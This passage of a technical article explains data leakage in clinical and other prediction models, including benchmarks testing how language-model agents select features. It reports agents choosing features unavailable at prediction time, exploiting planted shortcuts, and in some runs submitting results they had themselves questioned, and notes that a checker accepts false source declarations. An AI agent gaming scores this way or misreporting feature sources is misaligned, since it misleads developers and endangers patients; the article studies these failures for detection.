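| Synthetic records from several hospitals | Admission | Features generated as known at admission | Later complications, procedures, length of stay |
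| MIMIC-IV, 430,731 admissions | 24 hours after admission | Earliest laboratory values, from 6 hours before admission to 24 hours after | Later laboratory values, procedures, length of stay |
| Summary pages from 12 Chinese hospitals, 1,793,961 admissions | Admission | Diagnoses marked present on admission | Other secondary diagnoses, procedures, length of stay |

For the synthetic records, Bao and colleagues generated the leaking features from the outcome. They set the strength of the leak to match their earlier work on real deaths, where such features had raised the AUPRC from 0.242 to 0.444. They therefore assumed the size of the synthetic leak, and their findings are limited to what the agents did with it.

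The labels for the Chinese hospitals rely on present-on-admission indicators, which do not show when doctors made a diagnosis, so models counted as clean could still have some leakage.

Forward selection chose all three leaking columns in the synthetic data in each of 10 runs. The way Bao and colleagues had made those columns made this nearly inevitable, but the result is a useful baseline because the method involved no language model. Forward selection also chose leaking features in both sets of real records.

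When forward selection maximised AUPRC instead of AUROC, it again selected every leaking column in all 10 runs. It added the first one at step 2.6 on average, compared with 2.8 under AUROC.

### Why leakage raises AUPRC more than AUROC

On MIMIC-IV, the leaking features raised the AUPRC by 0.38 and the AUROC by only 0.07, compared with the same model refitted without them.

The reason is that the two measures count false alarms differently. Let *f*(*r*) be the share of non-cases flagged at the cut-off that catches a share *r* of the cases. The AUROC is 1 minus the average of *f*(*r*) over all values of *r*, and the frequency of the outcome does not enter into it. Precision does depend on that frequency, π:

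precision = π*r* / [π*r* + (1 − π)*f*(*r*)].

The AUPRC is the average of this precision over all values of *r*. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 patients die, and at some cut-off a legitimate model flags half of them and 4% of the survivors. That gives 1,000 correct alarms and 3,920 false ones. If adding a leaking feature cuts the flagged share of survivors to 0.4%, the false alarms fall to 392.

| | Without the leak | With the leak |
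|---|---|---|
| Survivors flagged | 4% | 0.4% |
| Precision if 2% of patients die | 20% | 72% |
| Precision if 50% of patients die | 93% | 99% |

Even if the leak lowered the share of survivors flagged by 3.6 percentage points at every cut-off, the AUROC would rise by only 0.036. The same leak greatly raises precision (the share of alarms that are correct) when deaths are rare but barely changes it when they are common, because a small drop in the share of survivors flagged removes many false alarms relative to true ones only when survivors far outnumber deaths.

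AUPRC therefore shows the effect of a leak better than AUROC does, provided the model is also refitted without the leaking feature for comparison. It is no safer than AUROC as a target for automated selection, because a leak can raise it even more.

### Stating the prediction time

Bao and colleagues also tested agents built on language models. Each agent ran Python code to examine the data, then submitted its choice of features and model. The researchers did not send patient data to outside companies, so agents that ran on those companies' servers received only synthetic records.

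One set of instructions asked for the highest AUROC and gave no prediction time. Another also required the model to predict at admission and use no later information. The table shows how many runs used at least one leaking feature.

| Model | Month (2026) | No prediction time | Prediction time stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | August | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | August | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
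| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-6-astra | September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

For the two newer models with ten runs each, the results depended entirely on one added instruction. But with so few runs, 0 of 10 is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%.

The August results are weaker evidence because the full logs of those runs are missing. The models, the companies' interfaces and some settings changed between the two months, so the table can't show that newer models follow the instruction better because they are newer. In August, adding a warning that someone would audit the model for leakage reduced DeepSeek V3's count to 5 of 10 and GPT-4o's to 0 of 10.

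In a first batch with DeepSeek in September, 9 of 20 runs produced no readable answer. Bao and colleagues raised the limit on the agent's steps from five to eight, ran a new batch and used that as their main result. The readable runs in the first batch showed the same pattern, with leaks in 3 of 3 runs without a prediction time and 0 of 8 with one.

Claude Fable 5.1 ran in a chat interface rather than through the program that tested the other models. It confirmed that the late features raised the AUROC, then left them out because they would not be known at admission. An earlier Claude model had selected leaking features in 4 of 4 runs, but on a different version of the task, so comparing the two results does not measure improvement.

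### Tests that disagree

Other tests from 2026 give less reason to rely on instructions. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents artificial prediction tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the score on a public test set but failed on hidden data. Two AI judges classified 57.1% of runs as exploiting the shortcut. A rule against leakage, duplicates and similar shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%.

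The conflict with LeakBench may be smaller than it looks from these numbers. Two of the three planted shortcuts were forms of train-test overlap, and the third task had no real signal, so none involved late features. An instruction to predict at admission rules out particular columns, whereas an agent given a general warning has to work out what to avoid. The models also differed.

*FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test more closely related to the problem of late data. A simulated investor asked four coding agents for a tested trading strategy and gave them a cutoff date for the data, which they had to find on the web themselves. The investor was satisfied in 35 of 120 sessions. In 15 of those 35, the strategy used data from after the cutoff or made trades before the signal that should have triggered them.

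The agents used recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, so a stated cut-off is evidently not always enough. Time pressure may explain some of the errors, since 70% of the agents' turns hit a five-minute limit. Only 55 of the 120 sessions passed the check on the data's dates, but this probably overstates the problem because sessions with nothing to check counted as failures. A model without tools, which could not fetch any data, failed all 30 of its sessions.

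Leakage also varies between models. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026) reports that 210 of 3,897 trading signals written by agents used the day's closing price for a decision at the opening. All 210 came from one model.

Modelling agents can find leaks that nobody planted. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026), a language model proposed features for predicting how well AI workflows would perform. One feature was the number of the search round that had produced the workflow. Later rounds built on the better workflows from earlier ones, so the round number predicted the score without describing the workflow. The researchers withheld the number from the model, which is more reliable than telling the model to ignore it.

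### Whether "reward hacking" is the right term

Bao and colleagues use "reward hacking" in their title but say they mean it descriptively and do not attribute intent. They call the runs without a prediction time "objective misspecification". In their view, an agent comes close to gaming the task only when it uses late features despite an explicit instruction not to.

Prasad and colleagues use a broader definition of reward hacking, which includes any submission that scores well but fails the intended objective, even if ordinary optimisation produced it. This is practical for counting bad models, since a hospital is no better off if the leak was unintentional. But the definition would also count forward selection as reward hacking, even though forward selection has no way of representing the rule it breaks.

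For the LeakBench runs without a prediction time, "incomplete instruction" seems more accurate. The developers asked for the highest AUROC, and the agents pursued it. The agents had not been told to predict at admission, when a patient's total length of stay is still unknown. A careful analyst would have asked when the model was meant to run. The newer agents' failure to ask is a real weakness, but a different one from ignoring a rule.

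The term fits some of the *BAITBENCH* runs better. In 34.7% of the runs in which both judges found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had exploited a shortcut, it explicitly questioned the shortcut's validity but submitted the result anyway. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 1.1% of such runs, and it more often described the shortcut as a successful strategy.

The instructions given to the agents also matter. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in the training and public test data, so agents could predict a new record from the average outcome of earlier records from the same user or device. This method is legitimate if the deployed model will serve the same users or devices, but it failed here because the hidden data contained only new ones. The basic instructions did not mention this difference.

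### Tracing features to their sources

LeakBench's checker looks up whether each feature's source columns are available at prediction time, regardless of how well the feature predicts. The agent must list the source columns of every feature it builds. A feature fails if any of its sources is unavailable or if it has no declared sources. In an early run, this rule caught a Claude model that had included a variable not yet available at prediction time in a set of counts.

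A simpler alternative to the checker is a filter that bans suspicious column names. Bao and colleagues compared the two by changing only the column names in the synthetic data. One version used codes such as "f_01", and another renamed "length of stay" to "severity_index". Forward selection chose the same columns each time. The checker caught the leak in all 10 runs under every naming scheme. The name filter caught it in all 10 runs with the original names, but in none with either set of new names.

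Clear column names may still help an agent that can read them avoid leaking features. A small language model, qwen2.5:14b, used a leaking column in three of five runs with the original names and in all five readable runs with the altered ones. These are too few runs to establish the effect.

The checker made no errors on 90 test submissions, but the answer key used the same availability labels as the checker. The test therefore shows that the checker applies the labels correctly, but doesn't test whether the labels themselves are right. *PaMIR* (2026), a collection of credit datasets, includes an example of how a label could be wrong. In one dataset, the remainder after dividing a loan's term by 12 reveals whether the borrower defaulted, even though the term looks like something the lender fixes at the start. A checker that had the term listed as available would allow it as a feature.

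Independent experts have not yet reviewed LeakBench's labels or rules. Bao and colleagues consider this its main limitation and call LeakBench a testbed for that reason. They are running a study with outside raters.

The checker also accepts false declarations. Bao and colleagues submitted a leaking feature but listed only clean columns as its sources, and it passed. For agents that write code, the checker can instead extract the sources from the code that ran, which makes it harder to get a feature through with a false list. The checker still misses leakage from preprocessing, such as scaling each value by an average that includes later patients, unless the agent declares the result as a feature. Like any check of dates, it would also pass lisinopril in the hypertension model.

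Reviewers also need to see the code. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a language model checking the work of AI research systems for leakage was right 45.5% of the time when it had only the finished paper, no better than guessing. It was right 80% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

The money-laundering system's test removes later events and checks whether a feature changes. It requires no declaration. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a version of this test for trading signals. This version can catch unintentional errors. For example, code that uses a common Python library to look up a price from before the start of a series can get one from near its end.

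*OncoTraj* (2026), a benchmark for predicting when lung cancer stops responding to a drug, now includes a similar test. Two features had summarised tumour DNA from samples taken after the prediction time. Removing the later samples lowered the AUROC from at least 0.92 to chance. This drop does not show how well a model without leaking features could do, because nearly every patient's cancer eventually progressed, which left little to predict.

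A test that replaces future data with random values can miss a leak if the cut-off falls on the wrong day. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) describes such a test on a trading system with deliberately planted leaks. A leak that reaches one day ahead shows up only if the agent makes a decision just before the cut-off. The agents made decisions every fifth trading day, and none of the cut-offs in the four 2026 runs came just after a decision, so the test passed a system that gave the agent the next day's return.

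A stricter approach is to stop the agent from writing data-handling code. In *AQuA*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) let agents build trading signals only from a fixed list of operations that each read only current or past values, so no combination of them can read future values. They argue that a second AI reviewing the code is not a reliable safeguard, because a faulty feature can look plausible and its high score can then influence later experiments. Restricting the operations does not protect against later revisions to the records themselves, so the agent still needs as-of data.

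## Repair the feature set and test it on live data

Deleting a suspect feature is the simplest repair, but it can discard legitimate information or leave the leak in place. The best repair depends on why the feature is illegitimate.

| Repair | When it makes sense | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature | Nobody can establish when or why its values were recorded | Any legitimate information it carried |
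| Use an earlier version | The system keeps dated versions | More missing and outdated values |
| Use another source, such as diagnoses from previous admissions | The information also exists somewhere safe | Little or no data on new patients |
| Exclude people already treated | The feature shows that someone already has the condition | No predictions for those people |
| Change the outcome | Staff record the outcome long after it happens, or not at all | Comparability with earlier models |
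| Move the prediction time | The value arrives slightly late and the decision can wait | Time to act |
| Narrow the claimed use | The model is useful for a different task | The original purpose |

Moving the prediction time later is easy to misuse, but it is reasonable if the person who acts on the prediction can wait. If the blood-loss figure in the transfusion example often arrives at 11:20, the hospital could run the model at 11:30 instead of 11:00. The model predicts transfusions from 13:00 onwards, so the blood bank would still have an hour and a half to prepare.

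### Deleting too much or too little

Deleting every drug from a sepsis model because antibiotics reveal the doctor's suspicion would also remove drugs that suppress the immune system. These drugs raise the risk of infection, and patients may have taken them for years.

Deleting only the obvious feature may achieve little, because other features can carry the same information. Suppose 5% of people take a blood-pressure drug, and a team removes the drug from its model's features. Three features remain: a kidney function test, a visit to renew a prescription and a referral for dietary advice. Each appears in the records of 70% of people on the drug and 20% of everyone else, independently of the other two. People with all three features who take the drug make up 0.05 × 0.7³, or 1.72%, of the population, and those who don't take it make up 0.95 × 0.2³, or 0.76%. So 69% of people with all three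 features take the drug, and the model can still identify many people who take it.

After deleting a feature, developers can check whether the remaining features still contain its information by training a second model to predict it from them. Accurate predictions show that they do, but that alone doesn't make the remaining features illegitimate. Age, for example, is a legitimate feature even though it helps predict who takes blood-pressure drugs. If the aim is to stop the model from recognising treated patients, excluding those patients works better than deleting one feature after another.

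### The hypertension task redesigned

The Maine model was meant to help prevent hypertension, but some of its AUROC of 0.870 probably came from identifying people already on treatment. Redesigning it for prevention requires different eligibility rules and a different outcome.

The new version would exclude anyone who, before prediction time, had a hypertension code, a prescription for a blood-pressure drug or readings high enough to meet the new definition of the outcome. Developers should search as far back as the records go. They must not use later events to choose whom to exclude. If the model runs on 1 January, someone who starts lisinopril in March has to stay in the data. *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage*, by Ghani, Walsh and Wang, includes excluding people because of later events among its ten errors.

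This exclusion also removes people who take the drugs for another reason, as most of the uncoded patients in the French records may have done. Some of these people are at high risk of hypertension and would get no prediction. But their outcomes would be hard to label correctly, because the drugs may hide a rise in their blood pressure.

A new case would be anyone who gets a hypertension code, has readings of at least 140/90 on two separate days, or starts a blood-pressure drug with no other recorded reason for it. The date of the earliest of these events would be the outcome date. The Indiana chart review suggests that this definition would find many cases that codes miss.

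The broader outcome has its own errors. People who see a doctor frequently have more chances to produce a high reading, so the model may partly predict who gets measured. Counting first prescriptions depends on doctors recording why they prescribed the drug. The new scores also would not be comparable with those of models that predict codes.

After making these changes, the developers should refit the model and report the old and new scores together. In an invented example of how much the eligibility rule alone can matter, 5,000 of 100,000 people without a hypertension code take a blood-pressure drug.

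| | On a drug | Not on a drug |
|---|---|---|
| New cases within a year | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Non-cases | 2,000 | 89,000 |
| AUROC within the group | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Suppose the original model ranks everyone on a drug above everyone else. A third of the cases then outrank nearly all of the non-cases, and the overall AUROC is 0.84. If the developers exclude the 5,000 people on a drug, the AUROC falls to 0.78, even though the model and the outcome are the same. The share of people who become cases falls from 9% to 6.3%, which by itself lowers the AUPRC.

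Developers therefore need three scores: the original model on the original population, the original model on the new population, and the refitted model on the new population. Comparing the last two shows what refitting achieved. If the developers change the outcome in a separate step, readers can also see how much that change affected the score. For prevention, the relevant score is the refitted model's score on people who aren't yet being treated.

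### Silent running

A repaired model may still depend on values that arrive late, and the most direct way to find out is to run it on live data. In silent running, also called a silent trial, the model scores real cases as they occur, but nobody acts on the results. *STEP* (2026) describes software for running such trials in pathology. One reason it gives for them is that some variables seem available in past data but are missing when the model has to run.

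*Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes a typical arrangement at Amsterdam UMC, a university hospital. Each morning, a model scores all cardiology outpatients due that day for their risk of an unplanned admission or death within two years. The scores are available for research, but staff do not use them to guide care.

If clinicians acted on the scores, they might prevent some of the predicted outcomes and make the model look wrong, or order tests that make it look right. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* therefore recommends that developers who measure how early a model's signals appear either show that the model did not influence care or include a comparison in which the signals are not displayed. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month trial in 2024 at a London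 children's hospital that stored length-of-stay predictions for 1,052 admissions of heart patients without showing the predictions to clinicians.

For each prediction, the system should save the time, the score, the model version and the value of every feature exactly as the model received it. Once the records are complete, the developers run their usual extraction code for the same people and prediction times. If the extracted values differ from the saved ones, the code is using data that the live model didn't have, or the live system is failing to deliver data that it should.

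In this invented example, a model scores 1,000 people, 100 of whom turn out to be cases. One of its features is a yes-or-no flag.

| | Saved at scoring | Extracted later |
|---|---|---|
| People with the flag | 40 | 130 |
| Cases with the flag (of 100) | 10 | 90 |
| Non-cases with the flag (of 900) | 30 | 40 |
| Share of flagged people who are cases | 25% | 69% |
| AUROC of the flag alone | 0.53 | 0.93 |

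The two versions agree for 91% of people, but 80 of the 90 late flags belong to cases. Among people without a flag at scoring, 89% of the cases got one later, compared with about 1% of the non-cases. Developers should compare the inputs separately for cases and non-cases. They should also compare them person by person, because the totals can match even when different people are flagged.

According to Ghani and colleagues, a common cause of such differences is that some events do not reach the database until a week, a month or even a year after they happen.

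### Why a later year of completed records is a weaker test

Testing on a later year can show whether a model still works after practice or the population has changed, but not whether its inputs would have been available when the prediction was needed, because the later records are usually also complete by the time of the test.

*Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed* compares two models from a large British hospital trust that predict which patients will need intensive care after planned surgery. The fuller model included features from the assessment before the operation. Both performed consistently across eight months of past data, so a test on later completed records would have raised no concern.

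The fuller model's performance dropped more on live data. The researchers measured how complete each feature was and found more gaps in the assessment fields in the live data than in the past data, which suggests that staff had filled in those fields afterwards. Live data also changed the choice of method, because the hospital's existing planning system had seemed better than the simpler model on past data but predicted less well on live data.

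A lower score on live data doesn't prove that a model had a leak. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a three-month trial in 2025 in which an AI system looked for drug side effects in 884 clinical notes. Its F1 score was 0.76, lower than on past notes. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of patients.

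A stable score also doesn't prove that every input arrived on time, because a late feature could go unnoticed if the model relied on it only slightly. In the intensive care study, researchers could explain the result because they had compared the inputs as well as the scores.

Silent running can also expose ordinary technical failures. *From prediction to practice* describes a silent test of a model that predicted, three to five working days ahead, which patients would miss an MRI appointment. The test was also a rehearsal of the whole process, from extracting the data to sending the predictions to staff. *P-WIN deployment* describes a 90-day trial of a model that predicted critical deterioration in a children's intensive care unit. The trial showed that some of the model's data requests failed intermittently and that staff would have had to check about 25 alerts for each correct one.

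*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as AUROC or precision, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was true of the patients on site. There are no formal guidelines yet, but according to *Artificial intelligence in context*, an international group called CANAIRI is developing some. A requirement to save and compare the inputs would be a useful addition, since doing so takes little effort and can identify the features responsible for a drop in performance.

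### Child-maltreatment screening in Allegheny County

Kapoor and Narayanan note that people often recommend limited live deployment for detecting leakage. They consider it suitable for products, where a rough idea of performance is often enough, but not for scientific claims that depend on small differences between models. They cite a tool that predicts child maltreatment as an example of leakage in a real application.

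Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone calls a hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, the tool uses government records to calculate a score from 1 to 20, which staff consider when deciding whether to investigate. The original version included a model that predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years.

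The leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan cite was train-test overlap, not the use of illegitimate features. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) explain it in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*. Each child named in a call had a separate record, and the developers had randomly held out 30% of the records for testing. Siblings from the same call, who tend to have the same outcome, could therefore be split between the training and test sets. Chouldechova and colleagues consider this the main cause of the inflated results. The developers had also chosen the model's 71 features using all the records, including the test records.

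The reported AUROC was between 0.769 and 0.783, but a copy of the model with features chosen only from the training records scored 0.74 on a corrected split. Chouldechova and colleagues say that some children appeared in both the training and test sets through different calls, whereas Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, say that only siblings did. Chouldechova and colleagues maintain that finding the errors earlier would not have changed the decision to deploy the tool.

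*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a separate problem in live use, where some inputs the tool used during calls differed from the same inputs recalculated later. Some live database queries had wrongly returned zeros. People's roles in a case had also changed, so the person identified as the perpetrator during the call might not be the one named later. Most of the scores shown to staff were still equal or close to the recalculated ones.

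Allegheny County's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains why live and historical data differed. The data used to build the tool contained finished entries, not snapshots of what staff could see during a call. Some of the code also looked for values in the final tables while they were still in temporary ones. Before launch, researchers had checked that the county's system and their own gave the same scores for the same people in historical data. This tested whether both systems ran the model correctly, but it couldn't show what the live inputs would look like.

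Measuring the tool's accuracy in a silent trial would have taken more than two years, because the outcome covers two years. Comparing inputs takes only as long as staff need to complete the records, and would probably have revealed the false zeros within weeks or months. A system should also save a failed query as missing, because replacing it with a zero makes a child with a long history of earlier reports look the same as one with none.

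Staff seem to have compensated for some of the errors. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher and about 30% of the rest. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that staff used other information to recognise when the displayed score was too low, which is plausible because staff could still see the original records. But an investigation may add information to a case and so raise the recalculated score, which would exaggerate how well staff spotted the errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues expected such changes to matter less than the zeros.

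The county used several of the repairs described above when it replaced the tool in 2018. It removed public benefits records and most mental-health fields because their contents no longer matched the data used to build the original tool. It kept simpler mental-health features, such as whether a person had ever received a service and how long ago. It also stopped predicting a second outcome, whether someone would report the child again, partly because repeated calls can come from a custody dispute. The new version had an AUROC of 0.76. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of the deletions on performance, because the county also added birth records and details of the allegation and changed the algorithm.

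### Outcome proxies in live data

Silent running would not have caught lisinopril in the hypertension model. The prescriptions were already on record when the model scored patients, so comparing its inputs with the later extract would have shown no differences.

According to *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, silent operation can only assess matters such as delays, missing values, coverage and performance at the intended stage of care. A separate comparison is needed to determine whether the alerts help patients or only cause unnecessary reviews.

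Reading the saved inputs can still help reveal a proxy. During the silent run, clinicians could review the 50 people with the highest scores, using only what was on record at the time, and mark those already being treated or investigated for the condition. If they mark 35 of the 50, the model is mostly flagging patients whom doctors have already identified. The developers should then change who is eligible or what they claim the model is for, even if it performs well on live data.

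## Review a model that someone else built

A referee who has only the paper can't refit the model or read the inputs saved during a silent run, and a hospital choosing between products usually can't either. But both can ask the developer questions, and a developer who has checked the features properly should be able to answer most of them from existing notes.

### Questions to ask, in order

| Question | A satisfactory answer | Ask for more if |
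|---|---|---|
| When does the model run, and who acts on the result? | A time that staff can recognise without knowing the outcome, a named user, and something that user can still change | The developers counted back from the outcome |
| Who is eligible? | Rules that use only what was on record by then and that suit the intended use | The rules exclude existing cases by diagnosis code alone |
| How does the outcome get into the records? | Which entry counts, who makes it and how long after the event | The developers calculated the outcome from measurements that are also features |
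| What are all the features? | A complete list with the source of each | The list has only categories, such as "clinical variables" |
| When could the system first read each value? | An availability time, or a rule for calculating one, with evidence | The dates show when events happened, not when staff entered them |
| Why does each value exist? | The reasons, other than the outcome, for each treatment, test or referral | A treatment for the outcome ranks near the top |
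| How much does the score depend on doubtful features? | Scores with and without them for the same people | There is only one overall score |
| Has the model run on live data? | A comparison of the saved inputs with a later extract | "Prospective" turns out to mean a later year of completed records |

The order matters because later answers depend on earlier ones. For example, nobody can tell whether a laboratory result arrived too late without knowing the prediction time.

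A satisfactory answer includes a detail that an outsider can check. "All features were available at baseline" has no such detail, so "The laboratory system stamps each result on release, and we used that stamp" is a much better answer. If the answer to a question isn't in the paper, the reviewer should treat the point as unresolved, not as proof of leakage.

### A worked review

This invented abstract describes a model for people with diabetes, who can develop ulcers on their feet.

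| Sentence in the abstract | What it settles or raises |
|---|---|
| Early referral to a podiatrist can prevent many diabetic foot ulcers. | Settles what someone could still change |
| We developed and tested a model to predict a first foot ulcer within six months. | Settles the horizon, but raises the question of when the model runs |
| We used the records of 48,210 adults with diabetes at 62 general practices and excluded anyone with an earlier ulcer code. | Raises the question of how many already had an ulcer that nobody had coded |
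| The outcome was a first diagnosis code for a foot ulcer. | Raises the question of how long staff take to enter the code |
| Features came from the 12 months before the index date. | Raises the question of what the index date is |
| We trained XGBoost on 70% of patients and tested it on the other 30%. | Settles that no patient is in both sets, which has no bearing on the features |
| An ulcer developed in 1,446 patients (3.0%). | Settles that the test set has about 430 cases, enough for a fairly precise score |
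| The AUROC was 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 0.95), compared with 0.76 for an existing risk score. | Raises the question of why the improvement is so large |
| The strongest predictors were prescriptions for wound dressings, antibiotics, podiatry visits, blood sugar and age. | Suggests that the model recognises ulcers already under treatment |
| The model can help practices refer patients before an ulcer develops. | Settles the intended use, which makes the dressings a problem |

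The index date is the most urgent thing to check. If the index date for cases is the day the ulcer was coded, the features include whatever staff did between finding the ulcer and coding it. The model would also have been tested on dates that nobody could have known in advance. A fixed date such as 1 January would solve the second problem, but a patient who has been getting dressings since November may well have an ulcer already.

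The other predictors need different treatment. People take antibiotics for many reasons, and podiatry visits may only show that a doctor rightly considers someone at high risk. Age is fine to use, and so is blood sugar if the result was available before the prediction was made.

The reviewer should ask how the developers defined the index date and how many cases had dressings before that date. The reviewer should also ask for the AUROC of a refitted model, and of the existing risk score, among patients with no sign of treatment for a foot wound. The developers can supply all this without releasing any patient records.

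Suppose they reply that the index date is 1 January and that 60% of the cases already had dressings. Among the untreated patients, the refitted model reaches 0.78 and the existing score reaches 0.74. The paper may still be worth publishing, but the improvement for prevention is 0.04, not 0.18.

### When to ask for code or records

A score far above earlier results justifies asking for more than written answers if no new source of information explains it. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a 2023 newsletter post, discusses a paper that reported 97% accuracy in predicting hit songs, although earlier studies had found hits hard to predict. The high accuracy came from overlap between the training and test data, which questions about the features alone would not have revealed. Other reasons to ask for more are a treatment, date or administrative field among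 the top features, a large share of missing values that the developers filled in, and a refusal to list the features.

To look for illegitimate features, a reviewer can read the code that extracts the data to see which tables and dates the developers used. The data dictionary should explain what those dates mean. A reviewer with permission to see records can also read the histories of a few high-scoring people in chronological order. The training code is the least useful part to review because it handles every column alike.

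Rerunning a whole study is much more work. According to *REFORMS*, the reporting checklist for science that uses machine learning, the editors of one special issue spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 papers and succeeded with seven.

Referees should make their requests before publication, while the authors still have a reason to comply. *REFORMS* cites a check of 1,792 papers whose authors had said they would share data on request. For 1,669 of these papers (93%), the authors did not share the data.

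Before committing to a purchase, a buyer can require a silent run, in which the model makes predictions on live data without anyone acting on them and the inputs are saved. This is possible even if the vendor keeps the model secret. *REFORMS* argues that, for models in everyday use, checking whether predictions come true is a better test than a checklist. A silent run can reveal features whose values are recorded too late to use, but not proxies for the outcome, such as lisinopril use in a model that predicts hypertension.

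### Civil war prediction

Kapoor and Narayanan needed code and data to find the errors in a set of political science papers. Researchers had come to believe that complex models, such as random forests, predicted civil war far better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. Kapoor and Narayanan started with 124 papers published between January 2016 and May 2021. Twelve of these focused on predicting civil war, reported tests on separate data and came with complete code and data. Four of the twelve had leakage, and those four were the only ones that claimed better performance for complex models.

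Only one of the four papers used stand-ins for war as predictors. In it, Aaron Kaufman (not the Kaufman who helped define leakage), Kraft and Sen predicted whether a country was at war in a given year. Their features included other researchers' counts of civil wars in progress. Some features, such as the rebels' aim and the war's duration, had values only if a war had started. Kapoor and Narayanan removed 13 such variables. For four others that a war can quickly change, including population and income per head, they used the previous year's values.

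The other three papers had a problem with imputation, which means filling in missing values with estimates. In the test data used by Muchlinski and colleagues, more than 95% of values were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values at all. They imputed the training and test data together, with software that also used the outcomes. A country's estimated agricultural exports therefore depended partly on whether a war had started there. Colaresi and Mahmood reused a dataset that Muchlinski and colleagues had imputed, and so did Wang.

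Kapoor and Narayanan classify this as a failure to separate training and test data. The imputed values would also fail the availability rule, because a forecaster can't use an outcome that hasn't happened yet. But "agricultural exports" looks legitimate in a list of features.

| Paper | Measure | Reported: complex model / logistic regression | Corrected: complex model / logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
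| Muchlinski and colleagues | AUROC | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.64 / 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | AUROC | 0.91 / 0.77 | 0.75 / 0.79 |
| Wang | AUROC | 0.94 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen | Accuracy | 99.0% / 98.7% | 97.4% / 97.2% |

The table gives the best model of each kind for the first three papers, and AdaBoost, which combines many simple decision trees, for the fourth. After correction, the advantage of complex models disappeared or became negligible. The corrected scores are less reliable as estimates of how predictable civil war is, because Muchlinski and colleagues' test data contained only 19 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan also caution that fixing the leakage does not make a test set with 95% missing values a good one.

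The accuracy figures for Kaufman, Kraft and Sen also need a stronger baseline. Theirs was to always predict peace, which is right 86.1% of the time. Predicting that each country will stay as it was the year before is right 97.5% of the time, and no corrected model beat it. A reviewer can ask for a baseline like this without seeing any code.

Kapoor and Narayanan say on their website that nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. That is plausible for the imputation, especially as Muchlinski and colleagues had not reported how much of their test data was missing. But a complete list of features with definitions would probably have been enough to reveal the stand-ins.

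### What the checklists can catch

Kapoor and Narayanan propose the model info sheet, a form with 21 questions that researchers fill in and publish with their model. In question 21, researchers argue that every feature is legitimate, meaning that it would be available in real use (which rules out late values) and "is not a proxy of the outcome being predicted".

The examples under that question are less reliable. One correctly excludes blood-pressure drugs as a feature for diagnosing hypertension. Another is about a civil war model, and its reason that "none of these features can lead to leakage" is that they all come from the previous year's data. The hypertension model also used only the previous year's data, so the same reasoning would have justified including the blood-pressure drug lisinopril. A single argument for "prescriptions from the previous year" could also have covered all 98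 drugs in the hypertension model.

*REFORMS* is a checklist of 32 items agreed by 19 researchers from several fields. Under item 6c, authors must justify that each feature is "legitimate for the task at hand and does not lead to leakage". The explanation of this item cites the hypertension drugs and the antibiotics in Epic's sepsis model, so a referee can point to a close precedent. Under item 3f, authors report the percentage of missing data separately for cases and non-cases, which could reveal a field that staff fill in only after the outcome. *REFORMS* suggests that referees who have doubts about a paper ask its authors to include a completed checklist in the revised version.

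The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024) is a guideline for reporting clinical prediction models, with 27 main items. Item 9b requires authors to define all predictors, "including how and when they were measured". Item 6c covers any treatments patients received and how the developers handled them, and item 27a covers what to do when an input is unavailable once the model is in use. A paper that follows these items gives a reviewer much of the information they need. However, the guideline warns that it isn't a tool for judging quality, and a paper can comply with it while reporting a model that uses an illegitimate feature.

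TRIPOD+AI's separate checklist for abstracts is even weaker. It includes a summary of the predictors but not when they were measured or when the model runs. With a suitable title and a registration number, the foot-ulcer abstract would satisfy nearly all 13 items on the checklist.

For judging quality, Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, provide 16 questions about how developers built a clinical model and 18 about how they tested it. A reviewer answers each on a scale from "yes" to "no", or with "no information", then rates the risk that the reported performance is wrong. Three questions bear on timing:

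- Question 2.3 is whether staff assessed the predictors "without knowledge of outcome data".
- Question 2.4 is whether the predictors were "available at the time the model was intended to be used".
- Question 3.4 is whether the interval between assessing the predictors and the outcome was appropriate.

Question 2.4 should catch discharge codes in a model that runs at admission. Lisinopril would pass that question, though a strict reviewer might object to it under question 2.3, because the doctor who prescribed the drug probably knew about the hypertension. But the wording of question 2.3 suggests a measurement, such as a radiologist's reading of a scan, so many reviewers may not think to apply it to a prescription.

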